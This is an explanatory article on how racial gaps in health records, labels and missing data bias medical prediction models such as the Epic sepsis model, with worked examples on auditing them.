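# Racial gaps in health data and how to audit medical algorithms for the bias they cause

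## How medical prediction models learn from records of care

Medical prediction models are computer programs that use a patient's record to estimate how likely the patient is to have a disease now or to suffer a later event, such as an emergency return to hospital. Hospitals, clinics and insurers use these estimates to decide who gets closer monitoring, an extra test or a place in a programme. Developers build the models from the records of earlier patients, and care has not reached all racial groups equally. Some groups appear less often in the records, have more gaps and errors in them, or undergo fewer tests, so a model can rate their members as healthier than they are. An audit for racial bias checks whether this has happened with a particular model, at which step it happened, and how it affected care.

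### One patient, from visit to care

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals use software to detect sepsis. Epic Systems, the leading US vendor of electronic health record software, sells a sepsis prediction model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version at four health systems. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using that version.

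Suppose a 68-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a fever and a fast pulse. A nurse records her temperature and blood pressure, a doctor orders a blood count, and a clerk confirms her address, insurance and race. A prediction model can use only what is in that record, so it lacks any information that staff did not ask for, measure or enter.

An input is a piece of information that a model uses to make a prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the Epic model has 66 inputs, out of 900 candidates. They include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medications, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

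Every 15 minutes the model turns the woman's inputs into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis. The hospital chooses a cutoff, and a score above it triggers an alert to the clinician. Wong and colleagues worked out which cutoff would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each health system and got 14, 29, 35 and 37. With a score of 30, the woman would set off an alert under the two lower cutoffs and none under the two higher ones. (Each system had tuned the model to its own past patients, so a 30 does not mean quite the same thing everywhere.)

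An alert does not automatically lead to treatment. A clinician may dismiss it, a nurse may examine the patient first, and the software may silence repeat alerts for some hours to spare the staff. Clinicians have reason to doubt the alerts, since only 13% to 26% of the hospital visits flagged at the cutoffs above involved sepsis. The decision rule is everything that turns a score into care: cutoffs, limits on places, referral steps and staff overrides.

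The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Epic's developers used a standard definition called Sepsis-3, and Wong and colleagues tested the model against the same definition. A patient counts as a case if clinicians order a culture of blood or another body fluid and give at least two doses of antibiotics, and a standard measure of organ failure worsens by two points or more around the same time. If the woman has sepsis but nobody orders the culture and the antibiotics, the data record her as not having it. Medical data often record untested patients this way. Wong and colleagues list this problem among the limits of their study, but an auditor should give it more weight, because a model trained on labels that depend on what clinicians did also learns their habits.

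To train a model, a developer takes many finished records and lets a program adjust the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The first Epic model was a weighted combination of inputs with fixed weights. The second is a long series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) explains that training programs typically add up the errors over all patients and make the total as small as they can. If Black patients make up a tenth of the records, their errors get roughly a tenth of the weight in that total, so the model can fit them badly without raising the total much.

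### How widely hospitals use such models

Besides sepsis alerts, prediction models produce scores that care programmes use to choose outpatients for extra help, such as phone calls from a nurse after discharge. Screening models pick out people without symptoms who should have a test, and image-reading software marks suspect areas on scans.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimate that 69% of US hospitals used predictive AI, based on a national survey of 2,203 hospitals that ran from April to October 2025. In a separate question about uses, 70% reported forecasting inpatients' health trajectories or risks, 59% identifying high-risk outpatients and 55% help with reading medical images. The survey did not ask about screening. The 69% estimate does not show a decline from the 71% sometimes given for 2024, because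 the earlier figure excludes hospitals that answered "don't know" and covers only models built into the record system.

Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from the vendor of their record system, 68% had models from other vendors, and 55% had developed some themselves. After adjusting for size, ownership and finances, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in the most deprived areas were six percentage points less likely to use predictive AI.

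The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also keeps a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized, including those that read medical images. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives a total of about 1,450 as of June 2026, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts the count above 1,600 by September. The list is a poor guide to which tools are in use, because it includes devices that may not have been bought and omits some clinical decision support software that US law exempts.

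Figures from elsewhere are less detailed. WHO/Europe reports that 32 countries, 64% of its region, use AI-assisted diagnostics, but this doesn't show how many hospitals use them. NAIC (2025), the association of US state insurance regulators, found that 84% of the health insurers in a survey by 16 states used AI or machine learning in some capacity, which could include much besides prediction.

### Ranking accuracy, missed cases and calibration

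For example, a model might give scores of 40 and 15 to two patients who have a serious infection, and 30, 10 and 5 to three who do not.

Ranking accuracy, or AUC ("area under the curve"), is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. For example, two infected and three uninfected patients make six pairs. If the infected patient has the higher score in five of them, the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Wong and colleagues found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for the Epic model.

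The false-negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model does not flag. With a cutoff of 25, the model flags the patients at 40 and 30 and misses the infected patient at 15. That is one of the two infected patients, so the false-negative rate is 50%. Many papers instead report sensitivity, the share the model does flag. The 60% sensitivity in the Epic study therefore corresponds to a false-negative rate of 40%.

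If every score were halved, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same, but nobody would reach the cutoff of 25 and the false-negative rate would rise to 100%. If this happened only to Black patients, because something in the data lowered their scores, an auditor who compared the AUC in the two groups would find 0.83 in both and miss that Black patients were getting no alerts. An audit therefore has to measure errors at the cutoff the hospital actually uses. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis care, calls for the same in clinical use generally.

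A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the actual rates, so that about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within each group. Suppose a model gives 100 Black and 100 White patients each a 20% risk of infection, and 40 of the 200 have it. The model looks calibrated, but if 28 of the 40 are Black, the actual risk was 28% for Black patients and 12% for White patients. If a score is not a probability, as with the Epic model, the auditor first has to tabulate how often patients with each score have the outcome, separately for each group, and then compare the tables.

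All of these measures depend on the label. Wong and colleagues compared AUCs by race and found no major deviation beyond what they would expect from differences in sepsis rates. At MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, their counts work out to sepsis in 1.3% of Black patients' visits and 2.3% of White patients' visits. The Black patients may have been younger or less ill, or clinicians may have ordered cultures and antibiotics for fewer of the Black patients who did have sepsis. The AUC cannot distinguish between these explanations.

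### Why values are missing

Missing data is information that nobody collected or entered. It differs from a recorded "no" or a normal result, though software often treats them alike. The reason it is missing determines what an auditor can do about it.

Lactate is a substance in the blood that tends to rise in severe infection. Suppose 200 patients have a true average lactate of 2.0, and some of their values are lost because a laboratory machine breaks down on random days. Because the breakdowns are unrelated to the patients, the average of the remaining values will still be close to 2.0, and the only drawback is a smaller sample. Statisticians call such values missing completely at random.

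Suppose a study includes 100 patients from each of two sites, and their true average on a lab test is 3.0 at the first site and 1.0 at the second, or 2.0 overall. The first site tests 90 of its patients, but the second has no laboratory of its own and tests only 30. The average of the recorded values is therefore 2.5, which is too high. Because every record includes the site, an analyst can correct this by giving the two sites' averages equal weight, which brings the result back to 2.0. Values like these are called "missing at random", a misleading name because the gaps follow a pattern that other recorded facts explain.

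In the last case, clinicians skip the test when a patient looks well and don't record why. The 100 patients with a test average 3.0, and the 100 without one would have averaged 1.0. Whether a result is missing depends on the result itself, so the data are "missing not at random". Reweighting the records cannot recover the true average, because nothing in them separates the patients who looked well from the rest. Records alone generally cannot show whether results are missing for this reason or because of differences between sites. Finding out requires testing a sample of the untested patients, or at least asking the clinicians how they decided.

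The Epic study has a gap of this sort. On the developer's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded scores from the first hour if no blood count had come back, and they excluded patients who had already met the sepsis definition by then. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. If slow laboratories explain the delay, much of it depends on the site. If staff judged some patients less urgent and drew their blood later, the gap could affect one racial group more than another, and no one could detect this from the remaining data.

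### Recorded race and the two kinds of proxy

Race is a social category that enters health data when a patient or clerk picks an entry from a list on a hospital's form. It may be missing from the record, entered late or different from what the patient would say. The categories are conventions. Wong and colleagues, for example, grouped Asian Indian patients with American Indian, Middle Eastern and multiracial patients under "other", and the race of 2% to 8% of patients was "unknown", depending on the site. Race still matters in an audit because it is associated with where people live, which insurance they have and how clinicians treat them.

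The word "proxy" has two meanings in this field. An outcome proxy is a label used in place of the outcome one wants to predict. *Fairness or Fallacy?* (Mudassir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, a care-programme algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. A race proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that partly reveals a patient's race; Xu and colleagues give the zip code as an example. Because of race proxies, a race-blind model, which leaves race out of its inputs, can still score racial groups differently, as can a race-adjusted model, which includes race. Each problem needs its own fix, because removing the zip code from a model's inputs does not correct a label that measures cost instead of illness.

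### An invented hospital and the question for the audit

In real data, nobody knows the true number of infections, which makes it hard to see how an error arises. This example therefore uses an invented hospital where the number is known. The hospital sees 1,000 Black and 1,000 White emergency patients, and the two groups are equally ill. Patients are "visibly high-risk" if the danger is plain on arrival, for instance from a high fever and low blood pressure.

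| Patients in each racial group | Number | Share with a serious infection | Infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly high-risk | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Low-risk | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

A model with correct data would give the high-risk patients a score of 30% and the others 5%, and would be calibrated in both groups. Its AUC would be 0.72, counting ties as half. With a cutoff of 20%, it would flag 200 patients in each group, catching 60 infections and missing 40, a false-negative rate of 40% for both Black and White patients. The model is mediocre but treats the two groups equally, so any gap that appears when the records, the label or the cutoff change must come from that change.

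Xu and colleagues point out that the common measures of fairness can all hold at once only in highly restricted cases, such as when groups have equal rates of illness. Real groups rarely do, so an auditor may have to choose which measure matters most for the decision at hand.

The audit checks whether patients of different races who need the same care are equally likely to get it when a hospital uses the model. If they are not, it tries to identify which step produces the difference.

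Researchers disagree about whether bias is usually best fixed by improving the data. Xu and colleagues write that collecting more data with good planning "is always the best solution" for a group with too few records. Mudassir and colleagues also say that repairing bias depends on data quality, with records from all ages, ethnicities and regions. Some evidence supports them. Face2Gene, a program that recognises Down syndrome from photographs of faces, reached 80% accuracy for Caucasian patients and 36.8% for African patients, which Xu and colleagues attribute to unrepresentative training data. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, describes a readmission model whose training data included less than 2% Hispanic and Asian patients, and says that nobody had checked how it performed for any subgroup.

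Others give at least as much weight to the label and the decision rule. Kshatri (2026) argues in *From AUC to Action* that hospitals should evaluate sepsis alerts by whether they change care safely and without worsening inequity, rather than treat a higher AUC as the endpoint. The algorithm that predicted cost supports this view. With twice as many Black patients in its data, it would have predicted their costs more accurately but still underestimated their illness.

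More records would not help at the invented hospital either. The groups there are already the same size, so if a model misses more infections among Black patients, the cause must be something else, perhaps a test that clinicians ordered less often for them or an input that works badly for them. Adding 10,000 patients whose records have the same flaws would not change the gap. But if a dataset has only 30 patients from some group, even a perfect label will not give a reliable estimate for that group, so it helps to start an audit by counting the patients in each group.

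## Count who is in the data and check how race was recorded

An audit starts with a table that gives, for each site and each recorded race, the number of patients and the number who had the outcome that the model predicts. Patients whose race is blank get a separate row. The auditor needs one such table for the training data and another for the test data, because the model may work badly for a group that is too small in the training data, and if a group is too small in the test data, nobody can find out whether the model works badly for its members.

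### Why some groups are missing

Patients enter a dataset only if a hospital or clinic treats them, keeps usable records and shares those records. *Synthetic Data and Health Equity* (Gallon, 2024) reviews why some people are missing. Researchers recruit from particular institutions or areas, privacy and consent rules limit sharing, and places with poor digital infrastructure contribute fewer records. Some communities have also grown wary of data collection because they have seen little improvement in their health from it.

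Insurance also affects who appears in the data. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, note that racial minorities in the US are less likely to have health insurance, and that Black and Hispanic patients use emergency departments more and may find it harder to see a family doctor regularly. A dataset from family practices will therefore tend to miss some patients who would appear in one from emergency departments.

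*Bias by Design* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) reports similar losses in a Spanish national project on AI for diseases of old age. Most participants lived in cities, because the hospitals were there. One study took its data from a private hospital, whose patients tend to be richer or better insured. The project did not study race, but choosing hospitals in these ways will shift a dataset's racial mix wherever race is correlated with income and neighbourhood.

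Exclusion criteria can change the racial makeup of a dataset. For an experiment with heart scans in *A systematic study of race and sex bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2022) kept only people without heart disease or risk factors for it. That suited their purpose, but they note that heart disease is more common in minority groups, so a rule like this removes a larger share of them. An auditor should count each group before and after every exclusion.

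### Who is in some widely used datasets

Gosciak and colleagues studied 5.3 million adults in the PRIME Registry, which collects records from more than 1,000 US family practices in all 50 states. Of these adults, 80% were White, 11% Hispanic, 8% Black and 3% Asian (Hispanic patients are also counted under their race). In a dataset this large, even a group that makes up 1% of patients has about 50,000 people.

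Image collections are much smaller, so even one that matches the population's percentages can contain too few people from a small group. UK Biobank, a British research project, has heart scans on which experts have outlined the heart, and many developers train on them. The counts in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues, 2025) add up to 5,778 people, of whom 4,690 (81%) were White, 387 (7%) Asian and 238 (4%) Black. To get equal numbers of Black men and women from this collection, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) had to use every Black man in it, 109 in all.

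Auditors often cannot count patients by race because the data do not include it. *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation* (Alqarni, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses prostate scans of 385 patients from five public datasets, none of which included the patients' race. For skin images, Gallon quotes a finding that the ISIC collection, on which many algorithms are trained or tested, lacks images "across diverse skin tones". *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions* (Thomsen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews in which 57% of US trials did not report race and fewer than 4% of FDA summary documents gave any information about it.

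### What a small group does to a model

Suppose two groups of patients attend different clinics, and the clinics' machines give different readings for the same healthy blood, 10 at the first and 14 at the second. A model has to learn a single normal reading for everybody so that it can flag abnormal ones. If 900 patients come from the first clinic and 100 from the second, the number with the smallest total squared error is the average, 10.4, which is off by 0.4 for the first group and 3.6 for the second.

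Raising the second group to 900 patients moves the number to 12, which is off by 2 for everyone. The second group's error falls by 1.6 and the first group's rises by 1.6, so the extra data only moves error from one group to the other. A model that has the clinic as an input can do better, because it can learn 10 for one clinic and 14 for the other. It still needs enough patients from the second clinic to learn the 14, since readings vary from person to person and the average of five could easily be 12 or 16. After a few hundred patients, more of them add little accuracy.

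Extra data from a group helps most when the group has few records, its pattern differs from the majority's, and the model is flexible enough to learn both patterns. If both groups have the same pattern, a record from the smaller group improves the model no more than any other record.

### Experiments that varied the mix

Extra data helped in a 2022 experiment by Lee and colleagues. They trained neural networks to outline the chambers and muscle of the heart on MRI scans. Doctors use such outlines to work out how well a heart pumps. Each of five training sets had 176 people, half of them women, and the share of Black people ranged from none to all. Every network then outlined the hearts of the same 84 people, half Black and half White. The Dice score measures how closely a network's outline matches an expert's. It is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas,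 so 1 is a perfect match. The table shows four of the five mixes.

| Black share of the training set | Median Dice score, Black people | Median Dice score, White people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.924 | 0.953 |
| 25% | 0.956 | 0.954 |
| 50% | 0.964 | 0.952 |
| 100% | 0.970 | 0.928 |

Replacing 44 of the White people with Black people closed the gap without lowering the score for White people. Replacing another 44 raised the score for Black people by only 0.008. A parallel experiment gave similar results for Asian people, whose score rose from 0.912 to 0.955 after the first replacement while the score for White people stayed at 0.944. When Lee and colleagues varied the share of women in the same way, they found no significant gap between the sexes.

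Even with a balanced training set, the networks scored slightly higher on Black patients' hearts. The researchers suggest this may be because White patients' hearts varied more. The measures doctors use, such as the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, showed no clear racial pattern, whatever the racial mix of the training set. A gap in Dice scores may therefore be too small to change anyone's treatment.

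Alqarni and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on prostate scans from 32 Black and 32 White patients, paired by age and prostate size. Balanced training gave the best results for both groups. Only the all-White training set produced a significant gap, and each 25-point rise in the share of Black patients narrowed the gap by about 0.006 on the Dice scale. With 24 training patients per model, the experiment could easily have missed other small differences.

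The racial mix of the training data hardly mattered in a study by Thomsen and colleagues. Their models predicted the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes an hour ahead, using the previous hour's readings. For each of 205 people, they built 11 training sets of 100 other people, ranging from all Black to all White. The typical error was about 2 mmol/L throughout, and switching from all-Black to all-White training data raised it by only 0.04 mmol/L more for Black people than for White people. After they adjusted each model to the person's own earlier readings, the difference was 0.02 mmol/L and no longer significant. Errors were 0.48 mmol/L higher for children than for adults, about twelve times the racial effect, so an auditor of these models should look at age first.

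Developers sometimes balance a dataset by discarding patients from the majority group, but this adds no information about the other groups. *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression* reports that this method did not fully remove the gap in AUC between Hispanic patients (0.713) and White patients (0.726). That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.17), though a similar gap in a second, probably larger dataset was statistically significant.

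### When more patients are not available

A developer who cannot recruit more people from a small group can give more weight to those already in the data. In a 2025 study, Lee and colleagues deliberately made a very unequal training set of 15 Black and 4,221 White people and tried three methods on it. Oversampling repeats images from the 15 Black people until they make up half of each training batch. Reweighing counts errors more heavily for smaller groups, so the model's errors on one Black person counted about 281 times as much as its errors on one White person. Group DRO trains the model to reduce the average error of whichever group has the highest average error.

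Oversampling significantly improved the results for Black people without significantly harming those for White people. An earlier study had found that the bias arose partly from areas of the image outside the heart, so the researchers also tried cropping the scans to the heart. Cropping improved the results for both groups and narrowed the gap, and oversampling then narrowed it further. On scans from 84 patients at a London hospital, they found no significant gap. Because cropping needed no new patients, it is worth looking for the cause of a gap before collecting more data.

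Synthetic data is another proposed remedy. A program generates artificial patient records from patterns in real ones or from rules that people write. Gallon describes how researchers used a program called Synthea to create 124,150 artificial patients and model the course of Covid-19. Synthetic records avoid exposing real patients, can stand in for data that privacy law keeps closed, and are useful for testing software. But a generator trained on data from 15 Black people's hearts can only produce variations on those 15, so it cannot supply a disease pattern that none of them had. It also copies the errors in their records. Gallon warns that synthetic data could worsen inequity if its makers ignore why the real data is missing. An auditor should count only real patients in the test set, because good results on artificial patients may only show that the model and the generator learned the same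 patterns.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a test set contains 10 Black patients with a disease, and the model finds 7 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 89%, which is roughly the range of true sensitivities that would make 7 out of 10 unsurprising. With 70 out of 100 the interval is 60% to 78%, and with 700 out of 1,000 it is 67% to 73%. These intervals use the Wilson method, which works better for small numbers than the usual textbook formula.

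The number of patients in a group who have the disease matters more than the size of the group, and it may be far smaller. In the Epic study, sepsis occurred in 1.3% of Black patients' visits at MetroHealth, so an auditor there would need about 7,700 visits by Black patients to get 100 cases.

Comparing two groups takes even more data. At the invented hospital, each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of them with infections. If the model caught 60 of the infections among White patients and 50 among Black patients, the gap would be 10 points, with an interval from about 4 points in favour of Black patients to 24 points against them. The auditor could not rule out a gap of zero. When the groups are small, "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the model works equally well for both, and a report should always give the interval beside it. An auditor can also pool data from several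 years or several hospitals, but this can hide a problem that exists in only one of them.

Merging small groups is a poor solution. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* tested four algorithms for predicting readmission after bowel cancer surgery, using data from 112,077 patients. The researchers compared how often each racial group got a favourable prediction, and the algorithms failed this comparison only for the group "Other", which made up less than 6% of the patients. That group mixed people of many backgrounds and may have included patients whose race staff had recorded wrongly, so it is hard to say who was at a disadvantage.

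### Blank, wrong and inconsistent entries

All these counts depend on the race field, which is often unreliable. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked records from the PRIME Registry to answers that the same 5.86 million people, or members of their households, had given to the US Census Bureau. Race was missing from the clinic records of 19.3% of patients, including 17.7% of White patients, 35.2% of Asian patients and 39.1% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. Where both sources had an entry, they disagreed in 8.0% of cases. The clinic records also understated the patients' diversity, with 21.9% non-White compared with 27.4% in the census data.

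Much of the disagreement comes from how clinics ask about race and ethnicity. About 136,000 patients were Hispanic in the census data but non-Hispanic in the clinic records, and 28% of them came from 10 of the 1,290 practices. Of the patients with several races in the census data but only one in the clinic records, 86% came from large practices that had no multiracial patients on record, probably because their forms lacked the option. An auditor can find such sites by tabulating race at each one and looking for categories that are empty or implausibly rare.

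Other comparisons give a wide range of error rates:

- Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, asked the families of 561 children at a Kansas City health system. About three quarters of the records matched the families' answers, but the records correctly identified only 35% of the children with more than one racial or ethnic identity.
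- *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a study in which records identified 71% of the patients who called themselves Black and 84% of those who called themselves Hispanic.
- Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, cite a New York City health system that had no race for 58% of its 2.5 million patients. Among patients who entered their own race, two thirds chose something different from the existing record.

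Tsalidis and colleagues trace many errors in race records to clerks who guess a patient's race from their name or appearance. They also describe a project that combines intensive-care records from several hospitals. Some of these hospitals offer more than 100 subcategories of race. Some have a "multiracial" box, while others let patients tick everything that applies. *Recommendations to improve race identification in health records*, a 2025 review, favours common standards but notes that they require costly coordination between agencies, hospitals and software vendors.

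Better forms would still not produce one correct answer for everybody. Ouyang and colleagues compared people's answers in different censuses and found that 7.2% had changed. Some people change how they describe themselves, and sometimes another member of the household fills in the form.

The source of race data can change a finding. Type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients than among White patients when race came from the clinics' entries, and 5.5 points more common when it came from the census entries.

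### When race arrives late

Gosciak and colleagues found that race reached the registry late for 73% of patients, and at least 60 days late for more than half. They measured the delay from the first date a practice could have reported a patient's race to the date the registry received it, so it includes slow data transfers as well as slow entry by clerks. Patients with late entries were older, visited more often and were less healthy. An early analysis that leaves them out therefore makes every group look healthier than it is, by an amount that differs between groups.

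To measure this, the researchers replayed an assessment of the first three months of 2018. Just after the quarter ended, 41% of the patients had no recorded race, and the share of Hispanic patients with a diabetes blood test looked 5.6 points lower than it did once everyone's race was known. In Arkansas, the early data showed no gap in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but three years later the data for the same quarter showed a gap of more than 5 points. The errors averaged 2 points nationally, but at single practices 13% of the estimates were off by more than 10 points.

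Delays in recording race could distort an audit of a model's errors, though Gosciak and colleagues did not test this. In the invented hospital, the model catches 60 of the 100 infections in each group. Suppose clerks have recorded the race of every White patient. Black patients who set off an alert stay longer, so clerks have time to record race for 55 of the 60 whose infections the model caught, but for only 20 of the 40 it missed. The auditor then sees 75 infected Black patients, 20 of them missed, and calculates a false-negative rate of 27%. The true rate is 40% for both groups, so the model wrongly appears to favour Black patients. If the model were worse for Black patients, the missing records could hide it.

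### Guessing race from names and addresses

Imputing a missing value means filling it in with an estimate. The usual method for race is BISG, or BIFSG when it also uses first names. It combines the racial makeup of people who share a surname with data on where each group lives. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.1% of all White people and 0.4% of all Black people. Multiplying gives 0.06% for White and 0.16% for Black, so the chance that a person with that surname and address is Black is 0.16 out of 0.22, or 73%. Many analysts then label the person Black.

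Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had reported their own race. Of the people whom BIFSG labelled Black, 74% were Black. But their counts show that it labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% of them as White.

Such errors mix the groups together. Suppose a model misses 50% of cases among Black patients and 30% among White patients. If a quarter of the cases labelled Black are really White, and a tenth of those labelled White are really Black, the auditor will measure 45% and 32%, a gap of 13 points instead of the true 20. This assumes the labelling errors are unrelated to whether the model misses a case.

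Guessing people's race can make a gap look smaller or larger, and the auditor may not know which. Xin and colleagues compared car insurance prices, which were $2.66 a month higher for Black than for White voters by reported race. When race was guessed with BIFSG, a method that uses names and location, the gap was $3.42. Mislabelling mixes the groups, which by itself would have shrunk the gap to $1.71. But BIFSG tends to label people according to the majority of their neighbourhood, and its errors were correlated with price differences that the voters' race did not explain. For Asian voters, the gap shrank from $2.04 to $1.77. The prices varied only with ZIP code, age and gender, so location matters more in this test than it would in most hospital data.

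Results from health records are mixed too. When Gosciak and colleagues used BIFSG to fill in late entries, their estimates for single groups got closer to the truth on all six health measures they studied, but their estimates of the gaps between groups improved on only three.

### Ask, wait, guess or give a range

Patients themselves are the best source of data on their race, and *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* notes that US federal standards prefer asking them. Asking can work well. Of the families Cowden and colleagues approached, 93% completed their survey. Tsalidis and colleagues recommend training staff to ask and telling patients why the hospital wants to know. They also cite a survey in which 28% of patients were uncomfortable giving this information to a clerk. Some emergency patients cannot answer. Patients may reasonably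 fear that staff will treat them differently or that the information will leak, so the hospital should limit who can see it. A hospital can hold race data for an audit without using it in the model.

Waiting is free and corrects much of the error caused by delays in recording race. Three years after the quarter that Gosciak and colleagues studied, 99.85% of the patients had a recorded race and the average error was below 0.1 points. But a faulty model could be in use for those three years. Waiting also doesn't help with the patients whose race is never recorded. They made up about 11% of the registry, and the researchers had to leave them out.

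Imputing race is quick and spares patients the question, but it requires names and addresses, which are themselves sensitive, and assigns people a race without their knowledge. Xin and colleagues recommend treating the result as a diagnostic rather than a definitive measure of discrimination. That seems right, since a model can still be unfair when the gap by guessed race is small. A large gap is a reason to collect better data.

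Auditors can report a range for each group's error rate instead of guessing the race of patients whose race is unknown. At the invented hospital, 25 infected patients are of unknown race, and the model flagged 5 of them and missed 20. If only the 5 flagged patients were Black, the false-negative rate for Black patients would be 20 out of 80, or 25%. If only the 20 missed patients were Black, it would be 40 out of 95, or 42%. The rate for White patients could be anywhere from 38% to 50%. These ranges overlap, so the auditor cannot tell from the data which group the model serves worse. Reporting only the 27% rate for patients recorded as Black would have hidden that. The ranges are valid only if the existing race entries are right, and with many blanks they can be too wide to be useful.

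Some auditors can also get race data from a trusted third party. For Ouyang and colleagues, the Census Bureau matched the clinic records to its own and removed names and addresses before the researchers saw the data. US law allows the use of such linked data only for statistics, so the clinics could not have used it to complete their patients' records.

A hospital should fix the dates of its audits in advance, whichever method it chooses. Gosciak and colleagues warn that providers could exploit late entries to get more favourable results. An auditor can prevent this by publishing a range on the first date, repeating the calculation on the same patients a year later and reporting both results.

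## Check which inputs are missing or measured badly

After counting the patients, the auditor makes another table showing the share of patients for whom each input is blank, with a row for each input and a column for each recorded race. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* reports missing data for a model that predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays. Two neighbourhood indices were blank most often, for 5.6% and 7.4% of patients, because the health system lacked some patients' addresses. Every other input was blank for fewer than 5%. But among patients of unknown race, 17% of the data were missing, and these patients tended to have conditions that made it hard to answer survey questions.

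A low percentage of missing values does not always mean the data are complete, because some record systems cannot show a blank. A diagnosis list contains only what clinicians entered, so a patient with unrecorded diabetes looks the same as a patient without diabetes. For each input, the auditor has to check what the software stores when staff enter nothing.

### How a gap becomes a wrong prediction

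Suppose two women of the same age both have heart failure. One has seen the same family doctor for years, who has entered the diagnosis in her record. The other has used three emergency departments, none of which entered it. Most models need a value for every input, so the software supplies a 1 for the first woman and a 0 for the second. The model gives the second woman a lower score, although she is just as ill and probably gets less regular care.

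According to *Potential source of bias in AI models*, a common practice is to fill in a normal value for any laboratory test that nobody ordered. The article also cites a 2017 study of 107 risk prediction tools based on health records, 49 of which did not account for missing data.

Developers treat a blank in a patient's record as a sign of good health because it often is one. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* (Perets, Stagno and colleagues, 2024), a review of 116 studies, reports that people in poorer health tend to have more data on record. But a blank can also mean that a patient could not get an appointment, or that nobody asked. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) points out that some patients leave a question unanswered because they fear a full answer will lead to unfair treatment. If these reasons are more common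 in one racial group, a blank means something different for that group.

### Dropping patients, filling in values and adding a flag

At the invented hospital, the model uses vital signs to separate high-risk patients, 30% of whom have a serious infection, from low-risk patients, 5% of whom do. Suppose 150 patients have no recorded vital signs. Fifty are high-risk Black patients whom nurses moved out of a crowded entrance without taking readings, and 15 of them have infections. The other 100 are low-risk White patients who looked well, and 5 of them have infections. The cutoff is still 20%. The table shows the results of the usual ways of handling missing values.

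| Treatment of the blanks | Score of the patients with blanks | False-negative rate, Black patients | False-negative rate, White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed, all readings taken | 30% (Black), 5% (White) | 40% | 40% |
| Fill in a normal value | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| Fill in the average value | about 10% | 55% | 40% |
| Drop the patients | no score | 55% | 40% |
| Add a "missing" flag | 13% | 55% | 40% |
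| Add a flag with a separate weight for each race | 30% (Black), 5% (White) | 40% | 40% |

Filling in a normal value doesn't harm the White patients, because they really were low-risk. Filling in the average value, which is between normal and dangerous, gives a score of about 10%, still too low for an alert.

Dropping patients with missing values can also mislead the auditor. Among the patients who remain, the model misses 40 of 85 infections in Black patients (47%) and 35 of 95 in White patients (37%), a gap of 10 points. Across all patients, the gap is 15 points. Dropping patients is safe only if whether a value is missing is unrelated to how ill the patient is.

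A "missing" flag is an extra input that is 1 if the value is blank and 0 if it is not, so the model can learn the risk for patients with blanks. Here, 20 of the 150 patients with blanks had infections, so the model estimates a 13% risk, which is wrong for both groups. If only the 50 Black patients had blanks, the model would estimate their risk at 30% and catch their infections.

Developers can also estimate a missing value from a patient's other inputs. If the nurse noted that a patient arrived by ambulance and seemed confused, a program could infer that the patient's blood pressure was probably low. This works only if the recorded facts explain why the value is missing.

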